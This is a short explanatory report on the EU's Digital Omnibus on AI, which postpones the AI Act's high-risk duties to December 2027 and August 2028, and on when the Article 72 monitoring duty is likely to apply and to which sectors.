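The EU has delayed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027, respectively.

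The monitoring duty in Article 72 will probably start on the same dates as the part of the Act that Cuatrecasas lists as postponed. Article 72 is outside that part, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are in that part. The duty will cover credit scoring and many medical devices, but not share trading or house buying. Driving software mostly comes under separate vehicle rules.
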